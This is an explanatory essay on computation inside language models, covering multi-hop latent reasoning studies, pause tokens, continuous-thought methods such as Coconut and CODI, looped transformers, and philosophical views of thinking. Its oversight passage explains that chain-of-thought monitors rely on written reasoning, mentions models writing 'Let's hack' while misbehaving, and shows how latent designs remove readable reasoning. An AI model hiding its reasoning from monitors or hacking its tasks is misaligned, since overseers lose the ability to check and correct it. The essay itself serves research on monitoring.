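# Whether hidden computation in AI models counts as thinking, and what it means for oversight

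## What happens inside a language model before it writes a word?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Before producing each one, it computes with long lists of numbers that its users never see. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this computation could count as thinking, and AI safety researchers worry that it could contain plans that nobody can check. The dispute is about the steps of the computation, not about whether the model is conscious, meaning whether it feels like anything to be one. These are separate questions because a process might work through a problem step by step without experiencing anything.

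In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would need two steps to answer this, first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. The model wrote out no steps, and the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. It may have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training, or it may have identified Texas first, in which case it must have represented Texas internally.

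Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this intermediate step in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built an approximate copy of the model from more legible parts called features, which are patterns of internal activity that often respond to one recognisable concept. When they used this copy to trace how the model got from Dallas to its state capital, Austin, they found features for Texas in between. They then tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features, but hardly changed the features for naming a capital of any kind. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Pure memorisation cannot easily explain this, since a memorised sentence about Dallas would not end in Sacramento. The model also used a direct route from Dallas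 to Austin alongside the two-step one, and the method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Still, one good case is enough to show that a model can take an intermediate step without writing it down.

### One pass through the layers

How the model works determines where such a step can occur and how many are possible. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one version of this design as standard across the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

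The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one: a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model. The vectors then pass up through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector twice. Attention compares the vector with those at its own and earlier positions, computes a weight for each, and adds in a weighted mix of what they hold. A feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time, then adds a further update. Stripped of its matrices, the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give of one layer is a sum:

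new vector = old vector + attention (this position and earlier ones) + feed-forward (this position only)

The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state because it lies between input and output. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record every number in it, but it is hard to know what the numbers stand for. After the top layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses them to pick the next token. One run through the layers, from bottom to top, is called a forward pass. Ge and Liao (2026) point out in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* that every forward pass has the same number of layers, whether the input is "what's 2+2" or a maze on a 30-by-30 grid.

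The new token then joins the text and the model runs again. At every attention layer, the model has stored two vectors for each earlier token: a key, which attention uses to compute the weights, and a value, which holds the content it mixes in. This store is the key-value cache. The explainer *KV Cache* uses the prompt "Time flies". If the model picks "fast" next, the following run only needs to compute vectors for "fast", and at each layer it reads the stored pairs for "Time" and "flies". So a good deal of internal state carries over from one word to the next, and the model adds to that state but never revises it.

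In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six models answer two-step questions like the Dallas one. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the middle step is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To rule out lucky guesses, they excluded any question that a model still answered correctly when "Imagine" or "the performer of" was removed. To find out what a hidden state represented, they copied it into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to describe the person or thing encoded in that state.

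When LLaMA 2 13B, a 40-layer model from Meta, answers this kind of question correctly, John Lennon can first be decoded at the last token of "Imagine" around layer 8. Around layer 15, attention moves the relevant information to the last token of the prompt, "is". Yoko Ono can be decoded there from around layer 17, and from about layer 33 the feed-forward updates push her name to the top of the prediction. These layer numbers are rough averages over several hundred questions, and the decoding found the middle step (here, John Lennon) at the first of these two positions in only 49% of cases.

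*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same decoding method on questions of up to four steps, and it also found the expected order with two steps. With four steps in Llama 3 8B, however, the final answer became readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject of the question (layer 5.6). The researchers propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. If so, a correct answer given without written reasoning is weaker evidence of step-by-step inference than the Dallas case suggests, and each claim of such inference needs support from its own intervention.

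### The only way back down

In the sum above, a hidden state at layer 20 depends only on hidden states at layer 19, at the same position or earlier ones. Information in a transformer therefore moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. Each move to a later token also takes it up a layer, because attention at one layer reads the output of the layer below. Even with the cache, what the model computed at layer 20 for one word is available to layer 21 and above for the next word, but never to layer 3.

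The token that a model picks after its last layer goes back in at the first layer. In a standard transformer, this is the only way information gets from later layers to earlier ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the large AI laboratories, bases its argument on this limit.

The lack of a route from higher layers back to lower ones has measurable effects. Biran and colleagues collected questions where a model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. Their explanation is that if the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact about his wife, even though lower layers do. They supplied the missing route by copying a hidden state from a higher layer into a lower one at the same position and letting the pass continue. Some choice of layers produced the right answer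 for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. The experimenters could search all the pairs of layers for one that worked, which a model in use cannot do, so the figure measures how often the model had the knowledge but could not reach it.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The model learned every individual fact and learned to combine some of them. It could handle a new combination only if the second fact had already served as a second step in training; otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance. The lower layers correctly represented the entity linking the two facts, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn an answer already found into output and had not been trained to look one up. When the researchers ran the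 hidden states through the same layers a second time, the model succeeded on every type of combination. This may also bear on an odd result in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), where models that had learned invented facts could not combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step, but could combine an invented fact with a natural one.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate text before its answer, uses the return path. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down your working in a hard maths problem. In the Dallas case, the model might write "Dallas is in Texas". The token "Texas" then enters at the first layer, and the whole stack is available for finding the capital. Ge and Liao find it strange that this helps, since the model already encodes the information and writing it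 out adds no knowledge. At least part of the explanation is that a result reached in a late layer has few layers left to process it, and writing it down lets the model process it again from the first layer.

Writing out reasoning before answering also makes the computation longer. In a 40-layer model, a chain of dependent steps in a single pass can be at most 40 layers long, even if the prompt runs to a thousand tokens. If the model first writes 100 tokens, each of which feeds the next, the longest chain to its answer is 101 passes of 40 layers, or 4,040 layers. Most of the recent growth in reasoning has come this way. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that the depth of a single pass has grown slowly in openly published models, while developers have lengthened the computation through longer written reasoning.

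Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested how well a range of models could answer multi-step questions immediately, without writing out their reasoning. One such question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Gemini 3 Pro fell to 34% with three steps, and every model was at or near chance with four. Gemini's scores are less certain because Greenblatt could not switch off its written reasoning and marked any answer that included some as wrong. Small models can do very little of this reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. They read three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and then had to give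 a birth year. They were right about 50% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

### Trace, state and computation

Arguments about hidden reasoning often confuse three things. The written trace is the text of the chain of thought. The hidden states are the model's internal vectors, including those kept in the cache. The amount of serial computation is the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before.

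A model's written trace never fully captures the internal states that produced it. When a model writes "Texas", it also stores vectors in a cache at every layer, and the model uses these vectors directly when processing later tokens. Information from later layers can return to earlier layers only through the written text, but the cache can also carry information forward to later tokens without it ever appearing in words.

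The amount of serial computation differs from the total amount of computation. Adding a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, but with enough helpers you can add them in pairs, then add the pair sums, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies this distinction to transformers, which do an enormous amount of computation in parallel within one pass but only a limited amount in sequence.

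Greenblatt's tests show the difference in practice. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and somebody's age at death, which it can look up in parallel. It was right 36% of the time when asked to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds one more step at the end of the chain. When Greenblatt added a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini's score on two-step questions rose from 46% to 60%. The count gives the model 300 or more extra positions at which to compute in parallel, with the same number of layers, but contains no reasoning for anyone to read.

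The length of a trace also doesn't determine how much computation happens between its words. *Physics of Language Models* calls silent reasoning and chain of thought "orthogonal", so a model that does two steps for each one it writes could reason twice as deep as a model that does one, in a trace of the same length. A long trace shows that a long computation was possible, but not how much of it was written out. It is possible to bound the longest stretch of computation without any writing. For a model that reasons in ordinary text, Sheffield and colleagues put this at a single forward pass, however long the whole run, because the count restarts at every token.

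Oversight of AI here means that people or automated monitors can find out what a model is doing, and why, in time to step in. If a model cannot do a hard task without writing out some of its reasoning, a monitor can read that part. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases like "Let's hack" while misbehaving.

All of this assumes that a model can pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing tokens, which is true of one design but not of others. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes anything, and a model with a continuous chain of thought feeds a hidden state back in as input in place of a word.

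## How can a model compute over many steps without writing words?

In a standard transformer, a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through text. Since 2023, researchers have built models that need fewer words between steps, or none. Some feed a vector back to the first layer instead of a token. Others run the same layers again before producing a word, or keep a state that they update as they process the text. The simplest method gives the model more computation to work with but doesn't return results from the last layer to the first.

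### Extra room, but no way back

A transformer that has read K tokens can use K vectors at each layer to predict the next token. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added M copies of a meaningless "pause" token to the end of the prompt and ignored the model's predictions until it had read the last copy, so that K + M vectors per layer fed into the answer. The pause token always enters as the same learned vector, so it carries no information about the question.

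"Think Before You Speak" tested whether a model answers better when given pauses, which are meaningless tokens that allow it extra computation before it responds. The researchers scattered pauses at random through the pretraining text and did not penalise the model for failing to predict them. They then fine-tuned it with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer. The one-billion-parameter model beat an ordinary model on eight of nine tasks. Accuracy rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When the researchers added pauses only at fine-tuning, fewer tasks improved, the gains were smaller, and the GSM8K score fell.

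Some recent large models benefit from filler without any such preparation. Greenblatt's counting test showed this with Gemini 3 Pro, and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports it in open models. When asked to add two facts, Kimi K2 improved from 27.3% to 35.6% accuracy with 50 counting tokens, and DeepSeek V3 from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. This fits the way attention works, because each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the model can't use dots placed before the question to process it.

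Filler tokens such as pauses add positions that work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. London and Kanade (2025) showed in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that pauses strictly enlarge the set of problems that transformers of fixed depth and limited width can solve. With enough pauses, these transformers can solve the problems in a class called AC⁰ if they use low-precision numbers, and those in TC⁰ if they use finer precision. Both classes contain problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, if it has enough parts working in parallel. TC⁰ also allows parts that output the majority value of their inputs. In the paper's experiments, two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones when they had pauses, but appeared unable to learn it without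 them.

### Feeding back a vector in place of a word

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that lets a model compute over several steps without writing words. A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode. The model still runs through all its layers, but instead of picking a token, it takes its last hidden state, called a "continuous thought", as the next input. After a set number of rounds, a second marker switches the model back to writing. In a 40-layer model, six continuous thoughts would put seven passes, or 280 layers computed in sequence, before the first word of the answer.

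Training is difficult because a text shows which word should come next but not which vector should. Hao and colleagues addressed this in stages. They first trained the model in the normal way on problems with written steps. Then they replaced the first written step with two continuous thoughts and trained the model to predict the remaining text. The next stage replaced the second step, and so on, until only six vectors remained between the question and the answer. Training scores only the text that follows the vectors and propagates the errors back through them, so the vectors need not reproduce the sentences they replaced.

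Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small, old model. It got 34.1% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% with no steps. It did much better on ProsQA, a logic puzzle about invented categories ("every yumpus is a rempus") with many dead ends, where it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% with written steps. They suggest that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a word commits the model to one.

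However, in the paper's control experiments, a model with the same staged training but pause tokens in place of the continuous thoughts scored 96.6% on ProsQA. A model with no extra tokens scored 95.5%. Nearly all the gain on that task therefore came from the staged training rather than from feeding the vector back. On GSM8K, the pause-token version scored only 24.1%, so feeding the vector back does seem to add about ten points there. Later experiments test whether the vectors work as reasoning steps even in that case.

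Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a form of imitation. One model handles each training question in two ways. As the teacher, it reads the question with its written steps and learns to predict this text and the answer. As the student, it gets only the question, feeds back its own hidden states to produce six vectors, and then has to answer. Both versions reach the words "The answer is:", and at that colon the method compares their hidden states:

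loss = a × (teacher's error on the text) + b × (student's error on the answer) + c × (gap between the two hidden states)

The gap is the average absolute difference across all layers, and training reduces it by changing only the student's hidden state. By the time the teacher reaches the colon, its hidden state has taken in the written steps through attention, so a student that matches this state should get much of the benefit of those steps. Shen and colleagues removed the final written step from the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it, and its hidden state would then hold little reasoning worth imitating.

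With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, nearly matching the 44.1% for written steps. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written steps. CODI was also about 2.7 times faster. In early 2025, it looked like a near-replacement for written reasoning on school maths.

The written steps in that training data were bare equations, about 25 tokens per problem. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, tested longer written steps. They used MATH, a set of harder high-school problems with written explanations averaging about 350 tokens. CODI's best score with the same Llama model was 9.9%, against 23.8% for written steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the gap was wider, about 15% against 53%. Llama's score fell from 9.9% with ten vectors to 7.9% with twenty. These tests cover only small models, maths and supervised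 training, so they don't rule out better results at scale. They do show that success on short equations is weak evidence of success on long arguments.

One weakness of CODI is that it uses six vectors for every question, easy or hard. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) describes a version that sets the number for each question, scoring 2.12 points higher than CODI with 20.9% fewer tokens. The paper also reports that using fewer vectors can make the model write more afterwards, which moves some of the computation back into text.

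### Running the same layers again

A model can also repeat some of its layers before it produces a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of this kind, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. It has an opening block of two layers (the prelude, P), a repeated block of four (R) and a closing block of two (the coda, C):

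e = P(input text)

s_0 = random numbers

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

next-token probabilities = C(s_r)

The opening block turns the text into vectors. The repeated block then updates a state once per loop, and the closing block turns the final state into a prediction. Each update uses the text vectors as well as the current state, which keeps the state tied to the question. The state starts with random values to encourage the model to settle on the same result from any starting point. The model stores eight layers, with two in the opening block, four in the repeated block and two in the closing block, so with 32 loops it applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

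Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops during training, with an average of about 32, so that the model could work with different numbers of loops. To save memory, they sent the error signal back through only the last eight. Unlike Coconut, their method needs no worked examples, because the model learns by predicting the next token in ordinary text.

On GSM8K, Huginn scored 0% with one loop and either 34.8% or 42.1% with 32, depending on how strictly the grader treated the format of the answer. The prompt contained worked examples and invited the model to write out its steps, so the loops supported written reasoning rather than replacing it. Scores on easier tasks level off after fewer loops. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short passage, Huginn scored 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32, according to the survey *Looped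 Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026). Huginn can also stop by itself once two loops in a row give nearly the same prediction. With this rule, it used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths.

A model that runs 132 layers should beat one that runs eight, so these results don't show that looping is a good use of the computation. In a fairer test, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, compared looped models of 28 stored layers with two ordinary models, one with the same number of stored layers and one with the same number of layer runs.

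| Model | Layer runs | MATH500 | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, run once | 28 | 12.8% | 29.1% | 25.2% |
| 28 layers, whole stack run four times | 112 | 20.8% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
| 28 layers, middle 12 run eight times | 112 | 32.8% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| 112 separate layers | 112 | 47.6% | 64.2% | 38.8% |

Looping the middle layers closed most of the gap to the 112-layer model on GSM8K and more than half of it on MATH500, a harder maths test. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it closed only a quarter. This makes sense if repeating layers gives the model more steps but no more space to store facts. In a larger experiment, with models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a looped model stored a quarter as many parameters as a 112-layer one and used the same training computation, yet matched it on MATH500 and beat it on GSM8K.

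### Carrying a state along the text

Recurrent networks are older than transformers. They read a text one token at a time and keep a running state, which each token updates. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, give the classic form:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the input at token t, h is the state, and f is usually nonlinear, for example a matrix multiplication followed by setting negative numbers to zero. The state passes from one token to the next without moving up a layer, which attention cannot do. A thousand-token prompt can therefore produce a thousand updates inside one layer, each depending on the one before, before the model writes anything.

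Most newer recurrent layers, including state-space models such as Mamba, use a linear rule:

S_t = A_t S_(t−1) + b_t

The matrix A_t and the addition b_t depend on the current token but not on the state, so a computer can merge steps before computing the state. Multiplying by A₁ and adding b₁, then multiplying by A₂ and adding b₂, gives the same result as multiplying once by A₂A₁ and adding A₂b₁ + b₂. The computer can merge neighbouring pairs of steps, then pairs of pairs, just as it can add a thousand numbers in ten rounds. Hardware can therefore finish a linear layer in a few rounds, even though the layer looks sequential.

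A nonlinear rule has no such general shortcut. Merrill and colleagues proved, under standard but unproved assumptions, that nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that linear ones cannot, and that this extra power prevents them from being parallelized as efficiently as transformers. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, they estimated that a transformer needs 16 to 20 sequential rounds and a comparable nonlinear network needs 256 to 400. In their experiments, only the nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. State-space models face the same trade-off. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proposed two small extensions that let such models track harder kinds of state, but offered a way to run only the linear one in parallel.

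Recurrent layers update only once per token, so, unlike loops and continuous thoughts, they don't let a model work longer on a hard question unless someone supplies more tokens or the model writes them.

### One rule, applied again and again

Most of these mechanisms have the same general form:

state_k = F(state_(k−1), input_k), with the same F at every step

In Huginn, a step is one loop, F is the repeated block, and the input e is the same at every step. In a recurrent layer, a step is one token and the input changes as the text goes on. In Coconut and CODI, a step is one continuous thought and F is the whole transformer. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shortens this to h_k = f(h_(k−1)), but each new thought also depends on the stored keys and values of the question and all earlier thoughts. The full state is therefore the latest vector plus a growing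 cache.

Pause tokens do not fit the form because no pause receives the previous pause's result as input. A single pass through an ordinary transformer does not fit it either. Each layer changes the hidden states, but each has its own weights, so the rule is different at every step, and the steps end at the last layer.

Written chain of thought is recurrent if the state is the text so far and the update function F runs the model and adds a token. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't separate hidden reasoning from written reasoning. The difference is whether the model passes back a word, which people can read, or a vector, which they can't.

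Designs also differ in how long the state lasts. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) notes that a looped model normally discards its looped state after producing each token and starts afresh for the next. Some of the work remains in the cache. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn, without extra training, could instead start from the state it had reached at the previous token, which reduced the number of loops by one or two per token on average.

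### How much a vector can carry

A hidden state can carry far more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as the answers to 17 yes-or-no questions. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Huginn's figures are similar. Its vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows exactly 16 bits per token, while its state has 5,280 numbers at each position, or 84,480 bits at 16 bits each.

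These numbers are upper limits, and a model may use very little of the space. Geiping and colleagues had two failed training runs before one worked. In one of the failed runs, the model learned early on to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32. Similarly, in Coconut's ProsQA tests, pause tokens did almost as well as continuous thoughts, even though pause tokens are identical every time and so carry no information. Many different vectors may also lead to the same later behaviour, in which case the differences between them have no effect.

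The comparison also leaves out the cache, which already carries vectors from earlier steps to later ones at every layer. Replacing the word with a vector lets more information through only on the route from the last layer back to the first, the one place where the model was limited to a word.

### What words and vectors are each good for

Vectors can carry more information than words, but Xu and Sato (2026) proved in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that hidden steps work better on one kind of problem and written steps on another.

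A problem can be treated as a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. A model that writes can work through this network one calculation per token, so the number of steps grows with the total number of calculations. A model that loops or feeds back vectors can do every calculation that is ready at the same time, so the number of steps grows only with the length of the longest chain in which each calculation needs the previous result. To add a thousand numbers in pairs, the model that writes would need about 999 steps, and the model that loops or feeds back vectors would need about ten.

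The formal result covers problems where the number of steps grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the input length n. With (log n)^k steps, latent models can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC^k, while written chains of the same length can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). Researchers generally assume that TC^(k−1) is smaller than TC^k, but nobody has proved it. The latent model's speed also requires a larger model, with more parameters as the network of calculations grows, and the proof allows a different model for every input length.

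Small experiments agreed with the theory. On arithmetic expressions, a looped transformer reached 99.4% accuracy with 4 loops, while a model that wrote 64 steps reached 82.5%. On a problem that required combining a sequence of 64 operations, 6 loops did as well as 32 written steps. A loop takes more computation than a written step because it recomputes the whole sequence, but Xu and Sato argue that the two take about the same time on modern hardware.

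An earlier proof showed that a looped transformer can reproduce m written steps in m loops if the model picks its words without randomness. Le and colleagues point out that the construction also needs m extra positions and a wider hidden state, so looping alone doesn't account for the result.

The advantage of written steps comes from randomness. A model usually samples each word from its probabilities and can then read back what it picked. This lets it run algorithms that rely on sampling, such as estimating how many solutions a problem has by trying random candidates. Hidden steps, as Xu and Sato define them, are deterministic until a word comes out. They proved that written chains can solve some counting problems that hidden ones cannot, even when both may take many steps. This proof also rests on an unproved assumption, that random methods can approximate some counts that no efficient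 deterministic method can. They also asked models to colour graphs at random. The writing model covered the valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped one repeatedly produced the same few.

This second result concerns randomness more than language. The proof doesn't cover a latent model that draws random numbers between its steps. Geiping and colleagues tried adding noise at every loop, but it didn't help in their early experiments. Xu and Sato suggest next studying text diffusion models, which refine a whole draft in rounds and combine parallel computation with randomness.

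### What it costs

A transformer can learn from all positions of a text document in one parallel pass because every input token is available from the start. A continuous thought is available only after the previous pass has finished, so Coconut needs n + 1 sequential passes to train on a problem with n thoughts. Yerram and colleagues avoided this with a method that predicts several tokens at once and feeds back the average of their vectors. Each training step was about twice as fast as CODI's, but the accuracy on MATH was no better, at 7.4%.

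Nonlinear recurrent layers have the same problem at every token of the pretraining text, and several groups worked on it in 2026. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) suggests using fewer layers with more parallel work in each, so each update finishes sooner. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* replaces the token-by-token calculation with two parallel passes. *M²RNN* (2026) is the least disruptive. It puts a single nonlinear layer into a model that otherwise trains in parallel, which improved accuracy with little loss of training speed.

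Looped models avoid the worst of this, since each loop can process all positions together, but they need far more computation than ordinary models of the same size. Training Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) says the main concern about looping is that, on a fixed training budget, adding parameters can improve a model more than adding loops, and it proposes a recipe to change that. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes the results of controlled comparisons so far as mixed.

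Hidden steps are also harder to learn, because no one knows what the right vector for each step is. Without its staged training, Coconut scored 14.4% on GSM8K, below the 16.5% of a model trained to answer straight away. Xu and Sato used looped models because they found Coconut harder to train. Training a looped model can fail too. In Huginn's first failed run, each loop mixed the positions together until every token had the same hidden state.

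Running more loops makes a trained model slower. Le and colleagues report that Huginn produced 726 tokens per second with 8 loops, 380 with 16 and 201 with 32. A standard cache also stores keys and values separately for every loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). The extra memory may be avoidable, since Huginn did no worse in a conversation test when it kept only four loops' worth of cache and overwrote the rest.

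Training methods designed for looped models are starting to improve their performance. Le and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a looped model's predictions at every loop, not just the last. It raised a 2.6-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 from 71.6% to 86.0%. The model could still write up to 2,048 tokens to reach its answer, so it was again combining loops with written reasoning.

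## What would make a hidden process count as thinking?

Philosophers disagree about what thinking is, and the main accounts pick out different features of a process. Three cases show where they differ. In a single forward pass, a model completes the sentence about Dallas with "Austin" straight away. With a written chain of thought, it first writes "Dallas is in Texas" and reads that back before answering. With loops in vectors, a model does repeated computation before it produces any word. A model like Huginn runs the same layers 32 times, and one like Coconut feeds back six hidden states.

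*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) distinguishes having a thought from thinking. Believing that it rained last night is having a thought, and moving from that belief to another, such as that the ground is wet, is thinking. The paper also assumes that thinking can be entirely unconscious. On this usage, a hidden state is at most a thought, while the change from one hidden state to the next could count as thinking.

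### The right role between input and action

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "think". He wrote that if the answer depended on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

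This test uses only the messages, so a model that gives the same answers gets the same result whether it wrote notes, looped or did neither. One argument for such a test is that people have little except behaviour to go on when they judge whether others are thinking. But the philosopher Ned Block pointed out that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and few people would say that it was thinking.

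Functionalists answer this objection by looking at what happens inside the system. They hold that a mental state is whatever has the right causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is a state that rain usually causes and that, together with a wish to stay dry, makes you pick up an umbrella. David Chalmers gives a general version of this view in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He argues that a physical system carries out a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, and that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind. The view is appealing because it seems arbitrary to deny thought to a system only because it is made of silicon, if its parts affect one another just as a thinking brain's parts do.

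The Dallas case meets part of this standard in a single pass. The internal state for Texas led the model from Dallas to Austin, as the thought "that's in Texas" would lead a person. But the state does little else, and a single pass can't take more steps over a harder question. Gottlieb and colleagues mention a further difficulty. Your visual system infers what is in front of you from ambiguous signals, but nobody says that you made an inference when you saw a cup, because the inference belongs to only a part of you. A forward pass may likewise be part of a larger system's thinking rather than an act of thinking itself.

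For a functionalist, it can't matter in itself whether a model keeps an intermediate result in a sentence or in a vector. If a looped model has identified Texas after ten loops and uses that result in the next ten, its state plays the same role as the written words "Dallas is in Texas", so either both are steps in thinking or neither is. This is the best argument that hidden computation could be thinking, but it only works if the model actually uses the intermediate result. Coconut did about as well as pause tokens on logic puzzles, which is a reason to doubt that models always do.

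Written text can fail the same test. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating human reports, with no causal link to how it had produced the poem. A chain of thought at least comes before the answer and so can influence it, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does in a given case.

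Functionalists usually ask for more than a single useful intermediate state, because they see beliefs as part of a network that also includes desires and actions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but no conclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires involve. If models lack these dispositions, a strict functionalist could accept that a model works through a problem in steps, whether in internal loops or in writing, and still deny that the steps are thoughts.

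### Thoughts made of parts

Jerry Fodor argued that people think in a "language of thought", a system of inner symbols that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. These symbols are not words of any spoken language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* links this hypothesis to the most popular version of the view that the mind is a computer.

The main argument for it starts from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and that people constantly have thoughts nobody has had before. This is easy to explain if the thought is built from parts for John, Mary and loving, because the same parts can go together in another order. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* cites the 1988 paper in which Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this argument against neural networks.

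Parts alone aren't enough. The thinker also has to move from one thought to the next because of how the parts fit together. Gottlieb and colleagues take an example of such a rule from the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum:

F(X)

If F(X), then G(X)

Therefore, G(X)

A system with this rule built in can infer "the stove is hot" from "the stove is on" and "if the stove is on, the stove is hot". It can do the same with other sentences of that form on any subject, although it may sometimes make mistakes. A system that goes from "stove" to "hot" only because the two words often occur together is not using the rule, even if it produces the same sentence.

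The evidence on a single forward pass is mixed. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, the model still named a capital, so the part that identified the state seems separable from the part that led it to give the capital. But Gottlieb and colleagues cite one study in which transformers did not use variable binding (keeping track of which item fills which role) and another in which they showed only a limited ability to recombine what they had learned. Both of those studies date from 2024 or earlier, so they can't settle the matter for current models, which are much stronger.

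The eight-layer transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts is a clear example of the limitation Fodor had in mind. It could use a fact as a second step only if the fact had been used that way in training, as if a person could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Running the same layers a second time removed the limitation. The model was small and its facts were artificial, but the result suggests why a loop might meet Fodor's standard when a single pass does not. A loop uses the same layers at every step, so a fact stored in them is available at every step.

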